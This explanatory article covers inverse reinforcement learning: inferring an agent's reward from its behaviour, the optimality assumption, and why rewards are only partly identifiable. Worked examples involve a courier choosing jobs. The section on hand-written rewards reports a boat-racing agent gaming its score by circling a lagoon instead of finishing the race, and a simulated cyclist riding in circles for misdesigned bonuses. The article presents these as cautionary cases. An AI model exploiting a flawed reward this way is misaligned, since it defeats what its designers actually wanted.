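# Inverse reinforcement learning and its circular need for a near-optimal policy

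## Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a driver, a foraging bee or a computer program. Researchers represent its goals as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step the agent takes, and look for one that would account for the behaviour they have recorded. IRL is the inverse of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a designer supplies the reward and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much of it as it can.

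Engineers have used IRL to teach a helicopter to perform aerobatics and to predict taxi drivers' routes, and AI safety researchers have studied it as a way for machines to learn human preferences. Most of this work assumes that the observed agent acts optimally, or nearly so, under its own reward. This assumption is awkward because nobody can check it without already knowing the reward.

### A model of sequential choice

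The usual setting for IRL is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in a state s from a set S and picks an action a from a set A. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The process is called Markov because this probability depends only on the current state and action. The starting state is drawn from a distribution μ₀. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. For a driver joining a motorway, the state would include the positions and speeds of nearby cars, the actions would be degrees of braking and accelerating, and P would reflect both the physics and the habits of other drivers.

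A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run, and the agent's objective J is its average over runs:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

Value functions break this total up by state. V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under policy π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows π from then on. Both obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, in which the value of a choice equals the reward of the next step plus γ times the value of wherever that step leads. For an agent that always chooses as well as possible the recursion is

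Q⋆(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

and V⋆(s) is the largest Q⋆(s, a) on offer in s. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest Q⋆. The gap V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a) is the price of taking action a once and behaving perfectly afterwards. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a policy can reach the highest possible J and still choose badly in states it never visits. An observer never sees those states either.

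The demonstrator, called the "expert" in much of the literature, is the agent whose behaviour serves as evidence. Its suboptimality is ε = J(π⋆) − J(π_D), where J is a policy's return under the true reward, π⋆ is the best possible policy and π_D is the demonstrator's policy. A demonstrator is near-optimal when ε is close to zero.

One more object makes the mathematics of IRL much easier. The occupancy measure of a policy, d^π(s, a), is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and action: the probability of being in s and taking a at the first step, plus γ times that probability at the second step, and so on. The objective then splits into two factors:

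J(π) = Σ d^π(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all states and actions

where R(s, a) is the average of R(s, a, s′) over the possible next states. The measure d^π depends on the policy and the world and has no reward in it, while the reward enters only as a list of weights. Averaging over next states is harmless as long as the transition probabilities stay put, but two rewards that agree on average in one world may come apart in another.

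Papers scale the occupancy measure differently. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, multiply it by 1 − γ so that its entries sum to one. This scales suboptimality by the same factor, to a tenth of its size when γ = 0.9, so readers need to know which scaling a paper uses to interpret its ε.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

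The forward problem starts from a complete MDP, reward included, and ends with an optimal policy. At least one always exists when the states and actions are finite in number. In terms of occupancy measures the forward problem is a linear program, meaning the maximisation of a weighted sum under linear constraints: choose non-negative numbers d(s, a) to make Σ d(s, a) R(s, a) as large as possible, subject to one balance condition for each state s′,

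Σ d(s′, a) over actions a = μ₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a) over all s and a

The visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. These conditions define a fixed polytope, and the reward only sets the direction of optimization. Reinforcement learning covers the harder case where the learner does not know P and has to find a good policy from experience.

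The inverse problem is to find R given S, A, P, μ₀, γ and the policy π_D. In practice the observer rarely has the whole policy and works from trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the goal as finding the reward that "best explains" either the policy or the trajectories.

In that definition, whether a reward function "explains" behaviour depends on how preferences are assumed to produce behaviour. A driver who brakes hard before an empty junction may care a great deal about safety, or she may have misread the junction. To infer her preferences from the braking, an observer needs a behavioural model, which is a function f that takes each reward function to the policy that an agent with that reward would follow. IRL inverts f by looking for an R such that f(R) = π_D, and there is usually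 more than one. Without some f, there is no basis for choosing one reward function over another.

In the simplest behavioural model, the demonstrator is optimal, with some rule for ties. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the demonstrator can make mistakes, but worse mistakes are less likely, because the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β Q⋆(s, a)). A larger constant β means a more reliable agent. In the closely related maximum causal entropy model, the agent values some randomness in its actions as well as the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, most current IRL algorithms use one of these three models. The real link between human preferences and behaviour is far more complicated, and they think a full account of it would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

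IRL also assumes that a step-by-step reward function R can capture the demonstrator's aims. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, in some environments, no such function can capture certain tasks.

### Why not copy the policy?

Inferring a reward looks unnecessary if the aim is a machine that drives like a good driver, since behaviour cloning fits a function from states to actions directly on the recorded data, as one would train a program to label photographs. In an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a cloned policy reproduces the expert's right turn at a particular intersection, whereas IRL searches for the features of the drive that made the turn a good idea.

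Ng and Russell, whose 2000 paper gave the field its first algorithms, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Succinctness is the easiest of these claims to accept, because a policy must specify what to do in every state, while a reward can often be a short weighted sum of features. Arora and Doshi describe helicopter research that summarised an expert pilot's preferences as a trade-off among 24 features, then used the resulting reward to train the aircraft.

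The argument for transfer goes back to Russell. A small change in the world, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, because the policy doesn't record what the actions were for. The reward still applies after the change, so the forward problem can be solved again. This argument is sound for the demonstrator's true reward, but less sound for the reward that an IRL algorithm returns, which may differ from the true one in ways that matter only in the new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard behavioural models, the remaining ambiguity in the reward is harmless in the environment where the algorithm learned it, but that this guarantee does not extend to new environments.

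Inverse reinforcement learning might also produce a policy better than the demonstrator's. A cloned policy inherits the mistakes in its data, but a program with the right reward can search for a better policy than any it has seen. The Gradient presents this as a long-run goal of the field. The goal is hard to reconcile with the usual behavioural model, which assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. If that assumption holds, no better policy exists, and if it doesn't, the reward was inferred from a wrong model.

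IRL and imitation also differ in what counts as success. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that uses IRL as an intermediate step towards a good policy. The learned policy is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. That is enough for someone who wants a working helicopter. But a wrong reward that produces the right behaviour is still a failure if the goal is to learn what a person values, and perhaps to act on those values in situations the person never faced.

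### When people write the reward themselves

A designer can write a reward by hand instead of inferring it. Arora and Doshi try this for a car on a motorway as another car is about to merge. Their reward gives +1 for an action that reduces the difference in speed between the two cars near the junction and −1 for an action that increases it. This leaves out the gaps between cars, so the designer has to add terms and then tune their weights against one another. A fuller reward for driving would have to specify exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

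Errors in a reward function can be hard to see in advance. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still be a good enough measure of success in the race. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to when they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way round the track.

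The program solved the forward problem here by finding a very good policy for the reward it had, but that reward was the wrong one. Reward shaping is the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps to make learning easier. DeepMind (2020) classes this case as a failure of reward shaping because the rewards for targets changed which policy was optimal.

OpenAI suggests learning from demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly all human players would try to finish the race. That seems right, but the recordings are not enough on their own. Human players do worse than the agent by the game's own score, so an observer must already believe they were playing well to treat their play as evidence for a different reward.

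Researchers have wanted to avoid hand-written rewards through several generations of methods. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), a paper on scoring how far a task has advanced, still gives reducing manual reward design as the purpose its approach shares with IRL.

### Origins

The inverse question is older than reinforcement learning. R. E. Kalman (1964) asked it about control laws, the engineer's term for policies. Given a control law, he wanted to find all the performance indices for which it is optimal. He answered the question completely, but only for systems with linear dynamics, a single control variable and a quadratic loss. Control theorists call this problem inverse optimal control. Economists asked related questions about how to estimate the aims behind decisions over time, and Russell's 1998 paper cites Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on firms' demand for labour.

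Russell (1998) brought the question into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its surroundings, including its body. Russell had in mind models of human and animal behaviour, where there is no designer who could say what the reward is.

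Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard mathematical form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms, the last for the realistic case in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. Their two motivations were apprenticeship learning, in which a learner acquires skilled behaviour from an expert, and discovering what reward a natural system, such as a foraging bee or a singing bird, is optimising. The second goal requires the true reward, although any reward that produces skilled behaviour is enough for the first. Yet Ng and Russell posed a single problem for both, that of "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". The problem's definition therefore assumed optimality from the start, and Kim and colleagues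 still describe this as the typical assumption in 2026.

### A courier with two jobs

A very small MDP can show what the assumption does. A courier at a depot can take one of two jobs. The near job yields a reward of x immediately. The far job requires one step of travel, which yields no reward, and then yields y. The day ends after either job. The rewards x and y are what the jobs are worth to the courier, which may differ from their fees. The discount factor is 0.9.

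At the depot, the action values are Q⋆(depot, near) = x and Q⋆(depot, far) = 0 + 0.9y. The occupancy measures give the same totals. If the courier always takes the near job, that choice has weight 1 and the total is x. If the courier always takes the far job, the journey has weight 1 and the delivery has weight 0.9, so the total is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × y = 0.9y.

When both rewards are known, the forward problem is trivial. If x = 10 and y = 12, the far job is worth 10.8 and is optimal, so a courier who takes the near job has a suboptimality of 0.8. If y drops to 11, the far job is worth 9.9 and the near job is optimal.

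Now an observer arrives who knows the layout and the discount factor but neither x nor y. The courier takes the near job.

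## What optimal behaviour reveals about the reward

Suppose the observer learns that the courier is optimal. The choice of the near job then shows only that x ≥ 0.9y. The courier may value the near and far jobs at 10 and 11, at 10 and −100, or at 0 and 0. Both jobs may even be unpleasant, at −9 and −10.5, since the courier has to take one of them. Another year of watching would not help much, because an optimal courier who strictly prefers the near job will take it every day.

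In the best case for IRL, the demonstrator makes no mistakes, and the observer knows both the world and the complete policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell's 1998 paper with the observation that the reward is not identifiable even in this case.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell found the general form of the courier's inequality. They assumed that the reward R(s) depends only on the state and that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Here R is a column of numbers, one for each state. P* is the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of the next state when the demonstrator acts there, and P_a is the corresponding matrix for an agent who takes action a in every state.

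The demonstrator's value function V obeys the Bellman equation V = R + γP*V, which rearranges to

V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R

In an MDP, a policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation improves on it. So compare the demonstrator's action in each state with taking a once and then returning to the policy:

R + γP*V ≥ R + γP_aV

The immediate reward R appears on both sides and cancels, and so does γ. Substituting for V gives the condition, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a fundamental theorem for IRL:

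(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The inverse in the middle equals I + γP* + γ²P*² + …, an occupancy measure whose entry for s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the demonstrator starts in s. Multiplying it by R gives the expected discounted reward from each starting state. The factor P* − P_a is the difference in next-state probabilities between the demonstrator's action and a. The condition therefore requires that the demonstrator's next state be worth at least as much, on average, as the next state after any other action.

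For the courier, the near site is worth x and the road to the far site is worth 0.9y, so the row for the depot is x − 0.9y ≥ 0. The courier has no choice anywhere else, so the remaining rows are 0 ≥ 0.

P* and P_a are known, so these are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. Setting R to zero, or to any other constant, satisfies all of them for any policy and environment. The inverse turns a constant c into c/(1 − γ) in every state, and the rows of P* and P_a each sum to one, so multiplying the result by P* − P_a gives zero. An agent that is indifferent to everything can behave in any way, including exactly as an agent with preferences would. Amin and Singh conclude that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference would have to misjudge some agents that do have preferences. Their definition of success therefore lets an algorithm return any reward when the true reward is constant.

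Ruling out constant rewards by assumption does not help an observer much. If rewards may depend on actions, a reward can still assign 0 to whatever the demonstrator does and −1 to anything else, as *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) mentions. This reward only restates the policy, and it has the same weakness as a cloned policy. It also makes every deterministic policy uniquely optimal for some reward, so even a complete record of such a policy could not contradict the claim that the demonstrator is optimal.

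### Choosing a reward by its margin

An algorithm has to return something, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes "natural heuristics" for the choice. Among the rewards that satisfy the condition, Ng and Russell pick the one that makes the demonstrator's actions beat the alternatives by the most. They maximise

Σ over s of { the smallest entry, over a ≠ π*(s), of [(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹R](s) } − λ Σ over s of |R(s)|

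subject to the condition itself and to a bound |R(s)| ≤ R_max. The first sum adds up the demonstrator's lead over the best alternative in each state. Without the bound, the program could increase that lead for ever by multiplying R by larger and larger numbers. The second sum charges for the size of the rewards, which, as The Gradient explains, favours solutions where only a few states have any reward. Everything here is linear or can be made so, and a computer can solve it quickly as a linear program.

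With a bound of 10, the courier's program is to maximise x − 0.9y − λ(|x| + |y|). If λ = 0.5, the answer is x = 10 and y = −10, which implies that the courier dislikes the far job as much as the bound allows. If λ = 0.95, the answer is x = 10 and y = 0. If λ = 2, the penalty makes both rewards zero. All three answers come from the same record of the courier's behaviour. If the courier actually values the jobs at 10 and 11, the lead is only 0.1, and the program will not choose those values because others give a larger lead.

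The margin rule is a convention for breaking ties among rewards that fit equally well. It would count as evidence if we had reason to think that demonstrators mostly face choices where one option is much better than the rest, but the record of an optimal policy can't show this. Amin and Singh, who generalise the rule, say that any such objective is ultimately heuristic. They tested it on 100 random 10 × 10 mazes, each with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They applied the program to a simulated agent's complete policy in each maze, using ten values of λ. Even for the best combination of maze and λ, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5.

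Later algorithms choose among the rewards that fit the data in other ways, most famously by maximum entropy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show that the best choice depends on what the reward will be used for, and that it need not be one of the rewards that fit the data. Choosing a reward that doesn't fit makes sense for someone hedging against many possible rewards, but it would be strange in a method for finding out what the demonstrator values.

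### The feasible reward set

The alternative is to keep every reward that fits. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, define the feasible reward set as all the rewards for which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, and they give a recipe for writing down its members. With rewards for states and actions, R is feasible exactly when

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a)

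for some function V of the states and some penalties ζ(s, a) ≥ 0 that are zero for every action the demonstrator takes. Anyone can generate a feasible reward by making up the values V and the penalties. V turns out to be the demonstrator's value function under the resulting reward, and ζ(s, a) is the price of taking a once.

Observing a deterministic demonstrator rules out some rewards but does not reduce the dimension of the space of possible rewards. The behaviour leaves one value of V to choose for each state and one penalty for each action not taken there. That makes one free number for every state-action pair, as many as an arbitrary reward has. The behaviour fixes the sign of each penalty but not its size.

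A demonstrator who mixes actions reveals more about the reward. An optimal courier who took the far job on only some days would have to be exactly indifferent, with x = 0.9y, whether she took it one day in ten or one day in two. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that, under strict optimality, only whether the demonstrator ever takes an action matters, not how often.

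The feasible rewards form a convex cone with its tip at zero, because the sum of any two feasible rewards is also feasible, as is any positive multiple of either. Kim and colleagues describe this cone using the polytope of occupancy measures. A reward is feasible if no point in the polytope lies further in the reward's direction than the demonstrator's occupancy measure, so the feasible rewards make up the normal cone at that point. The sharper the polytope's corner there, the wider the cone and the more uncertain the reward.

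Fixing the scale turns the cone into a bounded polytope. Kim and colleagues fix it by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which excludes the zero reward. The uniform reward is still allowed, and they warn that a solver may well return it.

Metelli and colleagues' definition requires the policy to be optimal in every state. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli require only that it earn the highest return from the starting states, because a fixed set of recordings shows only what the expert does from there. This looser definition allows every reward the stricter one does. If a courier always takes the near job and so never travels the far road, the looser definition allows almost any rewards along that road, provided that setting out on it never becomes better than taking the near job.

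Many algorithms shrink the feasible set by assuming more about the reward, for instance that it depends on the state alone, or that it makes the demonstrator's actions better than the alternatives by some minimum margin. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli prove that without such restrictions, a small error in the observer's estimate of the transition probabilities changes the set only slightly. With either restriction, a small error can change it greatly. In one of their examples, a demonstrator's action leads to one state with a probability just over a half and to another with a probability just under a half. If the observer estimates the first probability as just under a half, the observer will draw the wrong conclusion about which state must have the higher reward.

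### Changes of reward that preserve behaviour

Some of this ambiguity comes from changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour. The most obvious is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which only changes the units.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ of the states, the potential, with Φ = 0 where the process ends, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

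Along any run, the term γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The return of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason. Their gap ε from the optimal return does not change.

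Bonuses that do not come from a potential can lead to unintended behaviour. Klassen describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the bonuses had come from a potential, with no discounting, they would have totalled zero over each lap.

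Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that scaling and potential shaping always preserve the optimal policy, and that no other additive bonus is guaranteed to do so without assumptions about the MDP. They were writing for designers who wanted to add helpful hints to a reward, but the theorem also implies that an observer cannot detect these policy-preserving hints from optimal behaviour.

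The courier's walk to the far site can illustrate shaping. So far the walk has had no reward of its own, but some couriers may enjoy it. Suppose one courier gets a reward of 0 for the walk and 5 for arriving, while another gets 4.5 for the walk and 0 for arriving. At a discount of 0.9, the far route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the first and 4.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 4.5 to the second, so they rank the near and far jobs the same way, whatever the near job is worth. Their rewards differ by a potential of 5 on the road, which adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for the walk and subtracts 5 from the reward for arriving.

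*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) adds a change called S′-redistribution, which moves reward among the possible next states while keeping the average for each state and action the same. Suppose the near customer is at home half the time. A courier who values the trip at 10 whether or not the customer is in will act just like one who values it at 20 when the customer is in and 0 otherwise.

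Scaling, shaping and redistribution preserve the ranking of all policies from best to worst, and in a fixed environment only combinations of these three do so. An optimal demonstrator reveals much less than that ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy using every optimal action determines the reward only up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. These allow any values and penalties in the recipe above, as long as the penalty is positive for every non-optimal action.

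The distinction is clearer if the courier has a third option, going home. Under one reward, the near job is worth 10, the far job 9.9 and going home 0. Under another, they are worth 10, 0 and 9. The near job is optimal under both, but the second-best option differs. This difference doesn't matter if a program will find the best policy and follow it. However, Skalse and colleagues observe that real learning algorithms often fall short of the best policy, which is a reason to want the whole ranking right. A program that chooses the far job instead of the near one loses 0.1 under the first reward and 10 under the second.

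### When the setting changes

If the near job closes, the courier should go to the far site under the first reward and go home under the second. The courier's earlier behaviour doesn't show which reward is right. As Metelli and colleagues put it, seeing an action shows that it is optimal but not how bad the other actions are.

Changing the discount can make the two couriers who differ about walking choose different jobs. At γ = 0.5, as for a courier in more of a hurry, the far route is worth 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the one who cares about arriving and 4.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5 to the one who likes the walk. If the near job is worth 4, both took the far job at the old discount, but at the new one the first switches to the near job and the second does not. An observer who had inferred the wrong courier's reward would have predicted every choice correctly until the change, and could not have detected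 the error from any amount of data collected at the old discount.

Redistribution is worse still. In a district where customers are home nine times out of ten, the trip that was worth 10 to both couriers is worth 10 to one and 18 to the other. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any true reward and any two sets of transition probabilities. Redistribution alone, which is undetectable in the first environment, can produce a reward with any chosen average in the second, for every state and action where the transitions differ. This requires a reward that can vary with the next state. Rewards that depend only on the state and action leave nothing to redistribute, but the problem of the closed job still applies to them.

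So the argument for IRL over copying, that a reward still applies when the environment changes, needs an extra premise. In their work on transfer, Metelli and colleagues assume that every reward feasible in the old environment is also feasible in the new one, which amounts to assuming that the remaining ambiguity does not matter. They think this assumption is unavoidable when the observer sees optimal behaviour in only one environment.

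### Representational and experimental unidentifiability

Amin and Singh ask which parts of the ambiguity an observer could ever remove. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transitions and discount. With rewards attached to states, this happens only when one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent. They call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial. They also include the constant reward, which fits any behaviour and which no experiment can exclude.

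Adding a constant to the reward can change the optimal policy in problems that end. If each of the courier's steps earns an extra 1 but the end of the day still earns nothing, the longer route collects the bonus twice. With jobs worth 10 and 11, the value of the near route rises from 10 to 11 and that of the far route from 9.9 to 11.8, so the courier switches to the far job. Amin and Singh's result holds because they add the constant to every state, which would include an endless state after work.

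All other ambiguity is experimental unidentifiability, meaning that the observer has not seen the agent in a setting that would distinguish the candidate rewards. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square y has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases. Moving the walls can show which is true. In a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent heads for y, which shows that y is also rewarding.

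By this test, telling apart the two couriers who differ about walking is an experimental problem, even though their rewards differ only by potential shaping. We can distinguish them by observing them at a discount of 0.5 if the near job is worth between 2.5 and 4.5, but no observation at a discount of 0.9 is enough.

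## When noisy but near-optimal behaviour pins down the reward

Suppose the courier takes the near job on 73.1 percent of days instead of every day. A strictly optimal courier would do this only if she were indifferent between the jobs. But if she usually picks the better job, and makes fewer mistakes when the difference between the jobs matters more to her, the percentage shows how strongly she prefers the near job. We couldn't tell this if she took the near job every day.

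This is the idea behind the Boltzmann-rational model, which in full is

π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, b)), summed over all actions b

Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β [Q⋆(s, a) − Q⋆(s, b)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two actions, which an observer can estimate by counting how often each is chosen. If the observer knows that the walk to the far site gives no reward, the near job is worth x and the far job 0.9y. Odds of 0.731 to 0.269 have a logarithm of 1, so the observer now has the equation β(x − 0.9y) = 1 instead of the inequality x ≥ 0.9y.

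This only works if the demonstrator makes mistakes often enough for the observer to estimate their rate, so the closer she is to optimal, the more data the observer needs to measure her preferences. Suppose x − 0.9y is 2. With β = 0.5, the courier takes the far job on 26.9 percent of days, losing an average of 0.54 a day, and a year of records gives the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.12. With β = 5, she takes it about once in 22,000 days, so the observer would wait about 60 years for the first mistake.

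### Three models of noisy choice

The Boltzmann-rational agent is inconsistent in one respect. She errs at every step, yet Q⋆ values each action as if she would never err again. The maximum causal entropy model removes the inconsistency by giving the agent a reason to randomise. She maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + (1/β) H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ], summed over all steps t

where H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of her choice, which is largest when she picks every action equally often. Her best policy has the same exponential form as before, but with "soft" values that allow for her future randomness:

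π(a | s) = exp(β [Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)])

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, a)), summed over all actions a

The last line is a smooth substitute for the maximum in the Bellman equation. It approaches the true maximum as β grows.

The two models agree about the courier because she makes only one choice a day. Their predictions differ if the far site offers two jobs, each worth y. Suppose x = 11, y = 10 and β = 0.5. The Boltzmann-rational courier still takes the near job 73.1 percent of the time, since a second job of the same value doesn't raise the maximum. In the maximum causal entropy model, having two jobs to choose from adds (1/β) log 2, or about 1.39, to the value of being on the road, so she takes the near job only 59.3 percent of the time. An observer who used the wrong model would infer the wrong reward even from an exact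 count of her choices.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) also derives the model without assuming that the demonstrator values randomness. The derivation describes each step by a list of features, such as distance and time, and averages their discounted totals over the demonstrations. Many policies would produce the same averages. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most random of these policies, to avoid assumptions the data don't support. The weights of the reward function are then the Lagrange multipliers for the constraint that the policy match the demonstrated averages.

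An older model, maximum entropy IRL, assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. Without discounting, it is

p(τ) ∝ μ₀(s₀) × Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(β Σ R(sₜ, aₜ))

where τ is a trajectory and the product and sum run over its steps. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced it in 2008 and applied it to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes they had held back for testing, according to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

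The trajectory model matches maximum causal entropy when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, it predicts that the agent will seek risk. Suppose the courier, with β = 0.5, must choose between a sure 10 and a coin toss for 20 or nothing. Both are worth 10 on average, so the causal model predicts an even split. In the trajectory model, the sure option has weight exp(5), about 148, while the toss has half of exp(10) plus half of exp(0), about 11,014. The model therefore predicts that she will choose the toss 98.7 percent of the time. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the formula lets a high enough return make up for an unlikely outcome, as if the agent could influence chance. If the courier actually split her choices evenly, an observer using this model would wrongly conclude that she disliked something about the toss.

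### The same formula without mistakes

Economists arrived at the maximum causal entropy formulas from the opposite assumption, that people make no mistakes. In a dynamic discrete choice model, each action a has an extra reward η(a) that changes from day to day. The agent sees these shocks before choosing and always picks the action that maximises the total reward. Her choices look random only to the observer, who never sees the shocks. Rust (1987) assumed that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve. If its scale is 1/β, the probability that action a is best is exactly exp(β [Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)]).

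Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models assign the same probability to every possible record of states and actions. So when the courier goes to the far site on 26.9 percent of days, she may be losing 0.54 a day through mistakes, or she may be losing nothing because on those days it was raining near the depot or a friend was working at the far site. No record of states and actions can show which explanation is right, so an observer could know R perfectly and still not know how suboptimal the courier is.

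Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' reading and see no clear reason for people to care about the entropy of their own policies. That seems fair for a courier, but the other reading is literally true of a robot trained with an entropy bonus, because its training objective includes the entropy of its policy.

### What one environment leaves open

Knowing the gaps between action values is still not the same as knowing the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly what remains open for an agent who follows the maximum causal entropy model. Choose any function V of the states. There is then exactly one reward that produces both the observed policy and V as its soft value function:

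R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + (1/β) log π(a | s)

This is the same construction as for the feasible reward set, except that the observer can measure each penalty, −(1/β) log π(a | s), instead of choosing it. In a problem with 20 states and five actions, the reward has 100 entries, but the policy supplies only 80 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The missing 20 are the values of V, one for each state. They correspond to potential shaping, which noise does not reveal.

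Setting V to zero gives R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s), another reward that only restates the policy. It describes an agent who ignores the future.

Economists usually settle the matter by declaring some rewards known in advance. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that one such "anchor" action in each state is enough, provided the observer also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the scale of the noise. Suppose that the anchor a₀ pays nothing. Its soft value is then γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′), and the policy formula gives the same quantity as V(s) + (1/β) log π(a₀ | s). Equating them yields

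V(s) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′) − (1/β) log π(a₀ | s)

That is one linear equation for each state, with V as the only unknown. Because γ is less than one, these equations have a single solution, and the formula for R then gives every other reward.

In Rust's work on bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine, and the model included the cost of replacement. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues looked at people reading serial fiction. The anchor there was to stop reading, which had a payoff of zero.

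Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right. The model can fit the policy with any anchor, so nobody can tell from the data that an anchor is wrong, but a wrong one can ruin predictions about a new situation. In the courier example, the anchor at the depot is the zero reward for walking. On the road her only action is to deliver, so a second anchor there would have to fix y itself. An analyst who assumes that delivering also has zero reward will find βx = 1, fit her record exactly, and predict that she takes the near job 73.1 percent of the time at any discount.

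### A second discount factor

If the courier is in more of a hurry, with a discount of 0.5, and takes the near job 95.3 percent of the time, the log-odds are 3, so β(x − 0.5y) = 3. Subtracting β(x − 0.9y) = 1 leaves 0.4βy = 2, so βy = 5 and βx = 5.5. The near job is therefore worth 1.1 times as much as the far one, a ratio we can find by using the second discount in place of the missing anchor.

The observer still can't separate the scale of the rewards from β. A careless courier who values the jobs at 11 and 10 behaves just like a more careful one who values them at 5.5 and 5. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the same point about the scales of reward and noise. Changing the scale doesn't affect the ratios between rewards, so economists can still estimate how much a traveller would pay to save an hour.

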